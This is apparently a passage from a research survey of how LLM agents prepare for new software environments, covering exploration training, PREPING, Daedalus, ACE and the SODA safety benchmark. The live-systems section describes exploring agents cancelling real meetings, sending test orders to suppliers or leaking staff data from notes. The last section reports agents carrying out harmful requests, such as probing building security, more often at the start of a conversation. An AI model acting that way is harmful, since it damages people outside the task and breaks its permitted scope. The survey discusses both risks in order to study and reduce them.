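*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of *R*) ÷ (standard deviation of *R* + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the agent has a task, *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. When it is exploring without one, *R* is its ECC. The mix was five task attempts to one exploration.

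In the same bedroom, an agent with interleaved training explored for 49 steps and covered 87% of the checkpoints. It picked up a book, could not pick up a laptop while holding it, and noted that it could hold only one object at a time. The next table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rates when it both explored and performed the tasks.

| Training | No exploration first | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
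| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Interleaved | 77.2% | 79.5% |

An agent trained on interleaved exploration and tasks scored 5.6 points higher than one trained only on tasks when it explored before starting the task. It kept 3.3 points of that gain when it went straight to the task, so more than half of the benefit came from better behaviour during tasks. In failed runs, the agent trained only on tasks repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. The agent with interleaved training repeated actions 24.9% of the time and had a recovery rate of 20.1%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, scoring 68.4% after task training, 70.9% after interleaved training, and 73.1% when it also explored first.

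More exploration in training did not always help. On ALFWorld, a model trained on five explorations for every task solved 79.5% of the tasks when it started them directly and 73.2% when it explored first.

These agents had trained on other tasks in the same three simulators, so their environments were not entirely new to them. Ye and colleagues also tested versions of ALFWorld with moved objects, changed preconditions or distracting extra objects. The interleaved agent that explored first lost the least performance, though the setting was still a familiar kind of household.

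Some of what an agent learns in one household is also of little use in others. In one example, an agent explored a kitchen and then had to cool a mug there and put it on the coffee machine. It needed only seven steps, partly because it knew the exact cooling command and where to find a mug. The command would work in any kitchen in the simulator, but knowing the mug's location would help only in that one.

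### Too little exploration, and too much

On ALFWorld, notes from ten steps of exploration lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate below the 30.9% it achieved without them, whether the notes came from the task-trained or the interleaved explorer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to noise from incomplete exploration. The bedroom example suggests how this could happen. After ten steps, even the thorough explorer had visited only the bed, one of nine places in the room. Notes written at that point would have described the bed in detail and could have drawn the agent's attention away from the drawers and tables.

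*Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which notes on a set of business files misdirected the agent, pointing it to general pricing documents and away from two files that contained the figures it needed.

Their September 2026 study tested exploration more broadly and with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 explored each environment without seeing any tasks and could leave behind any files that might be useful, such as notes, indexes or scripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then did the tasks. Its average score rose on all six benchmarks, for example from 57.6% to 68.8% on AppWorld and from 18.3% to 22.4% on professional tasks in law, banking and consulting.

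Samuel and colleagues also varied the exploration budget from $1 to $50 on three of the benchmarks. Larger budgets clearly helped on only one, a set of legal tasks, where the score rose from 27.1% to 34.8%. The researchers suggest that models track their spending poorly and may continue the same strategy when they have more to spend.

Exploring more broadly did not reliably help either. On a benchmark of office documents, a fixed procedure that processed all 697 files did worse than methods that read fewer. On the legal tasks, methods that found a special tool for reading documents scored 35% to 38%, while those that missed it scored 22% to 31%. ECC would give that tool the same weight as any other checkpoint. A high ECC score is therefore most informative when the checkpoints resemble what users will need, which is hard to judge before any tasks exist.

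### Learning how a website responds

An unfamiliar website can respond to a familiar action in an unexpected way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents*, give the example of a travel site where clicking "Go" opens a calendar instead of showing flights. An agent that expects flights will plan the wrong next steps. Their method collects rules about such responses before the first task:

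1. GPT-4o invents ten personas for the site, such as a first-time user who wonders what happens if they search without choosing a date.
2. GPT-4.1 explores the site as each persona, for up to 30 steps.
3. After every action, a model compares the page before and after and writes a short rule. The explorer sees the rules so far, which encourages it to try something new.
4. Another model, o3, removes trivial and repeated rules. This reduced 334 rules per site to between 18 and 53.
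5. The harness adds the remaining rules to the agent's context for every task on that site.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites modeled on real ones. The table shows GPT-4.1's results.

| Part of WebArena | Tasks | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
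| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |

GPT-4.1's jump from 2% to 23% is the paper's most prominent result, but it amounts to about ten more tasks. The 2% baseline is also suspiciously low, since GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, solved 12% of the same tasks without rules. GPT-4o-mini did not improve with the rules, so they may have happened to fix a particular difficulty that GPT-4.1 had with these tasks.

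The paper reports an overall rise from 30% to 35% for GPT-4.1, but the results in the table give 33.8% and 34.6% when weighted by the number of tasks. The true overall gain may be less than one point because GPT-4.1 did worse on the three largest sites.

Chen and colleagues suggest that when a site behaves as expected, rules add little and the longer context hurts performance. The effect seems to depend on the model as well as the site. GPT-4.1 got worse with rules on the shopping site, but GPT-4o-mini improved there from 18% to 26%, and on GitLab from 9% to 18%. GPT-4o-mini's overall rate rose from 12% to 18%, which is consistent with its results on the individual sites. On BFCL, where the explorers pursued questions about the functions instead of playing personas, GPT-4.1 rose from 55.5% to 64.0%. Removing the trivial rules contributed 3 of those 8.5 points.

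GPT-4o-mini did about as well with rules from its own exploration (19%) as with rules from GPT-4.1's (18%). In Ye and colleagues' study, by contrast, small models' notes did not help. The personas may have helped GPT-4o-mini by giving it specific things to try, as may the limit of up to 300 steps per site and the use of a stronger model to remove useless rules. A weak model may therefore be able to explore usefully if the procedure is well designed. The exploration used about 7 million tokens per site, so it is worthwhile only if the agent will do many tasks there.

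Chen and colleagues also tried a method that needs no exploration. It adapts the model to the names and formats on the page during each task by adjusting a small set of numbers added to the model's last hidden layer. This method raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on WebArena from 17% to 18%, while rules raised it to 20%. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not normally offer.

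### Does training on tasks weaken exploration?

Ye and colleagues found that task training reduced free exploration in two small models, but they measured this in the same simulators where the models had trained. An agent trained in ALFWorld has already learned the simulator's commands and has less to gain from testing them, so lower coverage there does not prove that it would explore less in a new environment.

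Xi, Guo and colleagues tested agents directly in new environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (March 2026), although they measured task success, not coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. A model gained between 15 and 79 points in the environment where it had trained, but the average gain in the other four was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

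Task training did not usually make the agents worse in unfamiliar environments, but very little of the improvement carried over. Some scores fell sharply. After training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, the 7B model's score on the shopping benchmark WebShop dropped from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to rely on this list.

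Xi and colleagues also found that agents took fewer steps after training. In BabyAI, the 3B model's average fell from 10.76 to 4.19 turns after practice on easy tasks. They regard this as more efficient exploration, and in a familiar environment it is. Taking fewer steps could be a drawback in new software, where an agent needs extra steps to check its assumptions. In every environment, more than 10% of the trained agents' errors involved confirmation bias, meaning that the agent was overconfident and did not verify its conclusions.

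Training in several environments reduced these problems. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored slightly higher on TextCraft than one trained only on TextCraft (82.5 vs. 80.9), and its WebShop score barely changed. Training on more varied tasks may be an alternative to rewarding exploration directly, but neither study compared the two approaches.

Changes to the prompt or harness can also improve exploration without training. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 models search grid maps for symbols that they had to visit in a certain order. A move counted as an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new but neither approached an unvisited cell nor made other progress, or if it kept going in circles. Models with fewer exploration errors were far more successful (*R*² = 0.947),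 whereas errors in using known information were almost unrelated to success (*R*² = 0.006). The task makes this likely, since an agent must find the symbols before it can reach the goal.

In April 2026, adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. When the harness instead kept a list of visited cells, unvisited cells and completed steps, the rate rose to 92.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 51.9% to 88.9% with the same list. Much of the weakness therefore lay in keeping track of what remained to explore, which a harness can do for the model. A harness for business software could similarly list the tools an agent has not yet tried, but it could not list unknown facts such as the unit of `duration`.

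Park and colleagues removed all meaningful names from the main experiment so that models could not use prior knowledge. When they put names back in a small cooking task, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors. Familiar names can evidently guide or discourage exploration, depending on the model.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) compared language models with simple programs that first search widely and then concentrate on the best option found. The programs did better on every task and with every budget. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, often spent the rest of its budget searching near the first good value it found. Calling every read-only tool once is similarly mechanical, and a script could do it more reliably and with less compute than a small model.

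### Unreliable exploration in stronger models

Current models can explore far better than the small models in these training studies. *ExplorationBench* (September 2026) tested ten systems in two artificial worlds whose manuals are wrong. One is a small programming language whose hidden rules alter every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The systems ran their own experiments for four rounds and then solved new tasks without access to the environment. The table shows four systems' results in the programming language, with three explorations each.

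| System | Best exploration | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 3.8% of the tasks before its best exploration. When given extra turns without feedback from the environment, all ten systems solved between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the gains came from exploring.

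Results vary widely between runs, which is a problem for anyone who plans to explore once and keep the notes. Kimi K3's best and worst explorations ended 73 points apart with the same budget. In addition, 6 of 30 explorations finished at least three points below an earlier round. A company could run several explorations and keep the best, but it would need tasks to identify it. The problem may be smaller in ordinary software, where a model's existing knowledge is mostly correct. Samuel and colleagues' three explorations of AppWorld produced scores with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

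Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time.

### Exploring live systems

Researchers can reset a simulated household after each exploration, but changes to a live booking system persist. Ye and colleagues prompt the exploring agent to track which actions are reversible and to execute actions instead of assuming how they behave. In a live booking system, an agent following these instructions could cancel someone's meeting to test whether `cancel_booking` is reversible, then be unable to restore it.

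Exploration is more dangerous during training because the agent makes so many attempts. Ye and colleagues' settings allow up to 38,400 per model, about 6,400 of them explorations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, requires a sandboxed copy, a simulated back end or a dry-run mode for training web agents whose actions have real side effects. It reserves the live system for production, where it limits what the agent may do and how often, and has a human confirm risky actions. A single exploration before deployment involves far fewer actions, but one can be enough to do damage.

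*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) proposes branching, in which the agent works in an isolated copy of the live environment and its changes stay there. The agent would see realistic data, which a sparse test system may lack. But copying the data does not by itself prevent effects outside the system. If a branch of the booking system can still send orders to the caterer, the caterer will treat the agent's test orders as real. Someone has to block or simulate such connections before exploration starts.

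The notes can cause harm even if the exploration changes nothing. Samuel and colleagues warn that the notes may preserve private data or credentials, and recommend giving them the same access restrictions as their sources. Suppose the booking agent explores with an account that can read the staff directory and writes down employees' numbers. If the harness then adds the notes to every conversation, the agent could reveal those numbers to users who have no access to the directory. Chen and colleagues' filter for BFCL is meant to make the rules reusable, but it would also remove many such details because it prompts o3 to drop names and identifiers and keep general patterns.

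Samuel and colleagues also recommend giving the explorer as few permissions as possible and requiring approval for consequential actions. If the company has no separate copy of its booking system, it could create a test room and restrict the agent's account to bookings there. The agent could then create, change and cancel bookings to see how the real system interprets `duration`, without affecting anyone's meetings. The company could still require approval for each call to `order_catering`, or leave that tool out of the exploration.

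## Practising on self-made tasks before deployment

Free exploration mostly shows an agent what individual actions do, whereas users ask for jobs that combine several actions. An agent can learn these combinations from users' tasks, but then its early mistakes affect the first users. PREPING, which Choi and colleagues published in May 2026, has the agent practise on tasks it invents. In what they call the pre-task setting, the agent can try the tools but has seen no user tasks, so it has no direct evidence of what users will want.

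### Learning from users' tasks

The main method that PREPING competes with is ACE, which stores lessons in a playbook, a list of short entries such as strategies, pieces of code and common mistakes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, divide the work among three roles:

- **Generator.** It attempts a task with the playbook in its context and notes which entries helped or misled it.
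- **Reflector.** It reads the trajectory and draws lessons from it.
- **Curator.** It turns the lessons into new entries, which an ordinary program adds to the playbook.

ACE adds entries to its playbook one at a time because a model that rewrites its whole memory can lose most of it. In one AppWorld run with an older method, a single rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without memory. However, *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released ACE code does not prune the playbook effectively, so the playbook can grow quickly.

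ACE can build the playbook before deployment if someone supplies training tasks. Without them, it has to learn online, attempting each user's task with the current playbook and updating it afterwards. The first user therefore gets an agent with an empty playbook. If the booking agent reserves a room for fifteen hours instead of one, only later users can benefit from the lesson.

### How PREPING works

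PREPING keeps two memories. Proposer memory guides the practice and contains past practice tasks, the tools they used, their outcomes and facts about the environment. Solver memory is the playbook that the agent will use after deployment. Suppose that the booking agent has practised for a while and has called `search_rooms` 20 times but never `report_fault` or `change_booking`. One practice task then goes as follows:

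1. **Proposing.** The proposer reads the documentation and its memory, which includes the call counts and the fact that the Cedar room has a meeting at 10:00 on 14 April. It writes a task that needs the unused tools: report a broken projector in Cedar and move that meeting to another room.
2. **Solving.** The solver attempts the task in the environment, using the playbook built so far.
3. **Validating.** The validator reads the task and the trajectory, then scores feasibility (whether the environment allows the task) and completion (whether the solver did it), each from 1 to 5.
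4. **Updating.** The proposer memory records the attempt whatever the outcome. The playbook can change only if feasibility scored 5.

If *x* is the task, *τ* the trajectory, *v* the validator's verdict and *U* an update, the two rules are

*M*<sub>prop</sub> ← *U*<sub>prop</sub>(*M*<sub>prop</sub>, *x*, *τ*, *v*) after every task

*M*<sub>sol</sub> ← *U*<sub>sol</sub>(*M*<sub>sol</sub>, *x*, *τ*, *v*) only if the task was feasible

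A failed attempt at a feasible task can still improve the playbook. If the solver moves the meeting to an occupied room and then notices the waiting list, the playbook can gain an entry explaining that `slots` lists occupied times. If the proposer asks for lunch for a board meeting that does not exist, the task is infeasible, so the playbook stays the same and the proposer learns not to assume such a meeting. The standard setting has ten rounds of ten tasks. The reflector and curator come from ACE.

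To check the validator, Choi and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 AppWorld trajectories. People agreed with the validator on 92.3% of the tasks it admitted as feasible and on all of the tasks it marked as complete. However, people can also miss an error that leaves no trace in the trajectory. If the solver enters a `duration` of 60 for a one-hour meeting and the system returns only a confirmation, the validator may approve the run, and the playbook may then wrongly recommend minutes.

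### Results against other kinds of preparation

Choi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning, in every role. They compared PREPING with playbooks made from documentation alone and from free exploration. In guided exploration, the agent could also see which tools it had already tried. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Source of the playbook | AppWorld | BFCL | MCP-Universe |
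|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Documentation only | 54.7 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
| Random exploration | 54.7 | 46.1 | 33.1 |
| Guided exploration | 55.6 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| PREPING | 70.2 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| ACE, from training tasks | 67.8 | not tested | not tested |
| ACE, online | 71.3 | 51.6 | 41.2 |

The AppWorld figure averages the share of tasks solved on the standard and harder tests with the share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant. On the standard test, PREPING raised the share of tasks solved from 69.6% to 83.7%.

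Exploration helped a lot on BFCL and very little on AppWorld, where tasks combine more steps. The researchers suggest that exploring agents make shallow, repetitive calls that do not combine into a procedure. On MCP-Universe, PREPING's gain came mainly from financial analysis (59.2% to 70.8%) and 3D design (29.8% to 36.8%). Documentation alone raised the financial score to 67.5%, so most of that improvement did not require practice.

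PREPING scored higher than online ACE on the standard AppWorld test (83.7% against 80.4%), but online ACE scored higher on the harder AppWorld test (78.3% against 72.2%) and on MCP-Universe. Online ACE's scores include tasks it attempted while its playbook was still nearly empty, so its finished playbook may perform better than these averages.

PREPING also helped three other models on the standard AppWorld test, though less than it helped DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1 without reasoning rose from 52.4% to 57.7%, GPT-OSS-120B from 28.0% to 36.9%, and Qwen3-235B from 58.3% to 67.3%.

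The proposer depends on documentation, which is often poor. Removing the descriptions of arguments and the limits on their values lowered the standard AppWorld score only from 83.7% to 81.0%. Irrelevant documentation from another benchmark lowered it to 78.8%. On BFCL's basic tasks, the same noise lowered the score from 65.2% to 58.0%, about what random exploration achieved with clean documentation.

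### Which parts of the loop matter

Choi and colleagues then switched off parts of PREPING and measured what the practice covered. They counted the different tools called during practice and calculated weighted recall, which measures how well practice covered the tools used in the test runs, weighting each tool by how often those runs called it. Weighted recall can be calculated only after the agent has done real tasks. In the next table, "history" is the record of earlier practice and "facts" are the observations about the environment. The table reports success on the standard AppWorld test and BFCL's basic tasks.

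| Parts switched on | AppWorld: success | AppWorld: weighted recall | BFCL: success | BFCL: weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 65% | 59.5% | 53% |
| Validator | 78.2% | 63% | 62.0% | 51% |
| Validator, history | 81.5% | 67% | 60.8% | 97% |
| Validator, facts | 80.3% | 37% | 64.0% | 59% |
| All | 83.7% | 70% | 65.2% | 85% |

The validator matters most on AppWorld. After practising without it, the agent scored 22 points lower there than with no memory, even though the practice covered about as many of the relevant tools as practice with it. On BFCL, where the agent solved 43.7% of tasks without memory, unfiltered practice still helped. The researchers attribute the difference to BFCL's lower rate of infeasible tasks (9%, against 26% on AppWorld, with only the validator on).

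Adding history broadened the practice, as intended. On AppWorld, it raised the number of different tools covered from 69 to 82, but the share of infeasible tasks also rose, to 33%. Adding facts about the environment lowered that share to 16% and raised the number of tools to 87.

Coverage did not reliably predict success, however. On BFCL, practice with the highest weighted recall (97%) was followed by a lower success rate than practice with a recall of 51%. On AppWorld, practice that covered only 37% of later tool use did almost as well as practice that covered 67%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that wider coverage alone produces the gains. What the agent learns about each tool, and whether the lesson is correct, seems to matter more.

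### The coverage curve and early failures

Choi and colleagues also plotted how tool coverage grows as ACE learns from users' tasks. On AppWorld, ACE needed 58 tasks to match the coverage that PREPING had before deployment. On BFCL's basic tasks, ACE's coverage was still lower after all 200. Choi and colleagues call this lag a coverage cold start.

The paper gives no formula for the curve, which compares PREPING's coverage from practice with ACE's coverage from tasks that stand in for real use. ACE has no reason to call tools that users do not need, and missing those tools does no harm. On BFCL, ACE never caught up in coverage but solved 62.3% of the basic tasks, only about three percentage points fewer than PREPING. Even matching PREPING's coverage would not guarantee covering everything users need. With every part of PREPING switched on, about 30% of tool use in the AppWorld tests still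 involved tools that the agent had never practised with.

A more direct measure of early failures is the success rate on the first ten tasks, averaged over the 18 shuffled streams of AppWorld tasks.

| Method | First ten tasks | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, online | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| PREPING | 79.4% | 83.7% |
| PREPING, then online ACE | 82.2% | 86.1% |

PREPING's memory is fixed, so it cannot improve from one task to the next. Yet its success rate on the first ten tasks was 4.3 points below its rate on the full test, so the early tasks were probably a little harder than average. If all the methods faced the same streams, this would explain most of ACE's six-point early deficit too. PREPING led ACE by 5.0 points on the first ten tasks and 3.3 points overall, so most of its advantage was not specific to the early tasks.

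Starting with PREPING's playbook and then updating it with ACE worked better than either method alone. The combination averaged 76.3 on AppWorld, compared with 71.3 for online ACE and 70.2 for PREPING. On the two BFCL categories tested, it averaged 64.9, compared with 58.7 for online ACE and 62.3 for PREPING. Practice gives the agent lessons before the first user arrives, and users' tasks can then add lessons that practice missed.

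### Costs including preparation

PREPING builds memory before deployment rather than during it. For 585 AppWorld tasks, it cost $10.11, including about $1.60 for preparation, while online ACE cost $28.65. On BFCL, PREPING cost $6.51 and ACE cost $12.82. Excluding preparation, ACE cost 2.99 times as much per task as PREPING on AppWorld and 2.23 times as much on BFCL. At the AppWorld rates, the savings cover the cost of preparation after about 50 tasks.

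These savings are relative to ACE, whose memory updates alone cost $12.64, not to using no memory. Edy and colleagues found that PREPING's playbook raised the cost of one pass through the standard AppWorld test from $3.20 to $4.00, because the model has to process the playbook as well as the task.

Preparation also costs more with stronger models. When Samuel and colleagues ran PREPING on AppWorld with Claude models, 50 practice tasks cost an average of $24, or about 30 times as much per task as with DeepSeek-V3.2.

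### Testing the lesson as well as the task

PREPING's validator checks whether a practice task was feasible, but not whether the resulting advice helps. Daedalus, a system by Edy and colleagues, adds that check. An explorer writes a task with explicit success conditions and completes it before the solver attempts it. When the solver fails, another model writes advice, and the solver tries again from a fresh state with the advice in its context. Daedalus keeps the advice only if the solver succeeds three times in a row. The explorer makes the task harder if the solver never fails, and easier if it fails eight times in total.

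In the booking system, the solver might make a fifteen-hour booking instead of a one-hour one, be told that `duration` counts quarter-hours, and then succeed three times. If the model judging the attempts misses the first error, Daedalus will treat the task as too easy and store neither the correct unit nor the wrong one.

In October 2026, Edy and colleagues compared the two systems, using GPT-5.4-mini on the first two benchmarks in the table and GPT-5.6 Luna on AutomationBench.

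| Method | AppWorld | Tau2-bench, retail | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.3% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| PREPING | 56.0% | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Daedalus | 60.2% | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| Daedalus, with the benchmark's training tasks | 60.8% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ACE, with the benchmark's training tasks | 60.5% | 70.5% | 26.3% |

PREPING's gain on AppWorld is clear, but chance could explain its gains on the other two benchmarks. The makers of a rival system ran the comparison and built only one memory per method. The results still support PREPING's basic idea, since both systems that used self-made tasks did better than an agent with no memory on all three benchmarks.

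### Comparing preparation methods on six benchmarks

*Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel and colleagues' September 2026 study of exploration, was also an independent test of PREPING. It compared four ways of preparing material for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights and harness stayed fixed:

- **PREPING** practised on 50 tasks per environment. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and validated them, and Haiku 4.5 attempted them.
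- **Corpus2Skill** summarised the documents and sorted them into a hierarchy of topics for the agent to navigate.
- **An open-ended agent**, also Opus 4.8, explored freely.
- **An open-ended agent with an archive** could also run PREPING and Corpus2Skill and combine their results.

The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | No preparation | PREPING | Corpus2Skill | Open-ended | Open-ended, archive |
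|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP-G: research questions on 100,195 documents | 19.7 | 28.5 | **47.1** | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| OfficeQA: questions on 697 US Treasury bulletins | 54.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | **63.3** | 61.5 |
| Harvey LAB: legal work in a fictional firm | 26.0 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 36.1 | **36.6** |
| DABStep: analysis of payment data | 35.3 | 46.4 | 32.4 | 40.0 | **52.9** |
| APEX-Agents: banking, law and consulting | 18.3 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.4 | **23.3** |
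| AppWorld | 57.6 | 64.5 | 60.3 | **68.8** | 66.5 |

PREPING beat no preparation on every benchmark but never came first. The open-ended agents led on five benchmarks, though only their lead on Harvey LAB is large compared with the variation between preparations. On APEX-Agents, PREPING nearly matched the leader. Corpus2Skill clearly won on BCP-G, and it makes sense that an index helps most when there are 100,000 documents.

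All three declines came from Corpus2Skill. The one on OfficeQA is small enough to be chance, but those on Harvey LAB and DABStep look real. DABStep has only seven files, so an index is of little use. On most benchmarks, the instructions also required the agent to go through the index and open at least one document with a special tool, which may have kept it from searching in better ways.

The AppWorld result seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' finding that free exploration barely helps. One likely reason is that the explorer, Opus 4.8, is much stronger than DeepSeek-V3.2 and wrote its own notes instead of passing its trajectories through ACE's reflector and curator. Practice on complete tasks may matter most when the model is too weak to explore well without a goal. Each preparation with Opus 4.8 on AppWorld cost about $2, less than a tenth of PREPING's cost.

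Preparation can also replace repeated attempts. Without it, Haiku needed two to eight attempts at each task, depending on the benchmark, to beat the score of a single attempt with the best preparation. That comparison assumes someone can always pick out the best attempt, which is rarely possible in practice.

### Why more practice did not reliably help

On AppWorld, Choi and colleagues found that PREPING's success rate rose from 76.6% after 30 practice tasks to 83.7% after 100, but only to 84.3% after 300. In Samuel and colleagues' budget experiment, PREPING showed no sustained improvement on OfficeQA, APEX-Agents or Harvey LAB, although larger budgets helped the open-ended agents on Harvey LAB. PREPING stopped improving on Harvey LAB at about $5, which buys about 14 practice tasks at the average price in the main experiment, while $50 buys about 140.

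On Harvey LAB, PREPING was among the methods that missed the special tool for reading documents, and a larger practice budget did not close this tool-coverage gap. One reason may be that more practice teaches little if it keeps relying on ordinary file commands.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because the budget experiment did not include AppWorld. AppWorld has a large set of documented tools, so the proposer can keep finding new combinations. In a document collection with few tools, a playbook of procedures may soon contain most of what an agent can learn from practice.

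### When prepared guidance misleads

The DABStep results show how preparation can help. An empty list in one of the benchmark's fee rules means that the rule applies to every value, but the manual explains only what an empty field means. PREPING's playbook also explained empty lists. Another task involved classifying a shop with a fraud rate of 9.92%. Without notes, Haiku invented a category of "above 9%" and failed all ten attempts. The notes from the open-ended agent with the archive listed the real categories, the highest of which is "above 8.3%", and Haiku succeeded in all three attempts when it had them.

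Incomplete notes, however, can mislead an agent. One APEX-Agents task asked for a revenue figure for the software company ServiceNow, and the numbers were in two image files. The same method's notes did not mention these files and sent an agent to general pricing documents instead. The agent assumed 1,000 customers with 150 users each and answered $146.2 million, but the correct total was $1,438.2 million. Agents without notes found the images by listing the directory and succeeded in six of ten attempts, while agents with notes failed all nine of theirs. Samuel and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often notes mislead agents.

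The notes in this case were incomplete rather than false. A validator like PREPING's would not catch what the playbook leaves out, because it checks each practice task only against that task's own trajectory. A company could reduce the risk by having the notes list the files or tools that the preparation did not examine, so that the agent can check them itself.

Memory from real tasks can also lower success rates. On AutomationBench, Edy and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which learns from a single attempt at each training task. It lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 31.7% to 19.1%. The rate also fell with ACE, to 26.3%, but that drop is small enough to be chance.

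### How closely practice resembles users' requests

PREPING's practice tasks are much shorter than the test tasks. On AppWorld, they averaged 9.5 steps, compared with 19.1 on the standard test and 24.3 on the harder one. On BFCL, they averaged 3.5 steps, compared with 9.4 to 13.1 on the tests. Long failed runs don't fully explain the difference, since successful AppWorld runs took 9.2 steps in practice and 17.7 on the standard test.

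Practice tasks are also more clearly defined than real requests. The proposer's instructions for BFCL require tasks that fit in a single request and forbid vague ones such as "look around". In Samuel and colleagues' version, every question must have exactly one type of answer. These rules make practice easier to judge, but the agent gets little experience of users who leave out a date or change their minds. Because the validator rejects infeasible tasks, the playbook also contains few lessons about when to stop. PREPING still raised the score on BFCL's missing-function tasks from 28.3% to 50.2%, perhaps because those tasks also contain many ordinary calls.

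An agent can still learn parts of longer tasks by practising on short ones. In Samuel and colleagues' AppWorld results, PREPING made no difference on the easiest tasks but added 18 points on those of medium difficulty and 7 on the hardest. It added 14 points on tasks with two applications and none on those with three. These breakdowns are exploratory, but they suggest that practice helps most with tasks a little harder than the agent can already do.

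Edy and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running Daedalus on both self-made tasks and the benchmarks' training tasks. The training tasks gave scores that were 0.6 points higher on AppWorld, 2.5 on tau2-bench and 4.0 on AutomationBench. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, so self-made tasks provided most of the benefit.

But benchmark tasks are a lenient test, because people who know the software write them as clear requests that a program can score. Practice tasks may resemble benchmark tasks more than a hurried employee's requests, and none of these studies measured success with real users.

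A few real requests can help. When Choi and colleagues gave PREPING ten solved AppWorld tasks to start from, success on the standard test rose from 83.7% to 85.1%. The booking company could ask its staff for similar examples from recent requests before it connects the agent.

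## Safety at the start of a session

Practice can give the booking agent a playbook before its first user arrives, but every session still begins with an empty conversation. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents carried out more harmful requests at the start of a conversation than after completing some ordinary tasks. They call this the cold-start safety gap. Unlike a cold-start failure, it may remain even after an agent has gained experience with the software, such as a year of using the booking system.

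### The SODA benchmark

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues measured the gap with a benchmark called SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents). It has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, a calendar and a portal for patient records. Each environment has three to eight tools and five scenarios, and each scenario has five harmful requests, for a total of 400. The depth, *D*, is the number of ordinary tasks before the harmful request. Each test has four steps:

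1. A program draws *D* ordinary tasks from the scenario's pool of 20. One calendar task is to check who is free at 2 p.m. on Tuesday.
2. The agent completes these tasks by calling tools and reading the results. The whole exchange stays in its context.
3. The user makes the harmful request, for example to search the calendar for gaps in a building's security so that someone can enter without permission.
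4. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the full trajectory and decides whether the agent carried out a harmful action or intended to.

The safety rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds neither. Every request appears at eight depths from 0 to 20, so differences between depths cannot come from a different mix of requests. The harmful request always comes from the user, so SODA does not test instructions hidden in emails or web pages.

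### Results for seven models

The table gives safety rates averaged over three runs. The last column shows how much of the gain from 0 to 20 tasks came with the first task.

| Model | No earlier task | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks | Share of gain from first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% | 59% |
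| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 50% |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 45% |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 54% |

Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start. The two Llama models made most of their gain with the first task, while Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from one task and was still improving at 20.

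Gemma4-26B improved by the fewest percentage points, but it also started with the lowest share of unsafe outcomes. Its share fell by about half, from 17.1% to 8.2%. Both Llama models and both Qwen3 models also saw a drop of about half, so the effect is more uniform in relative terms than in percentage points.

The overall rise is clear, but five of the seven models have small dips, none larger than two points. Gemma4-26B, for example, fell from 87.7% after one task to 85.8% after three. The rise is therefore not strictly monotonic, as Sun and colleagues describe it, because a monotonic rise never reverses.

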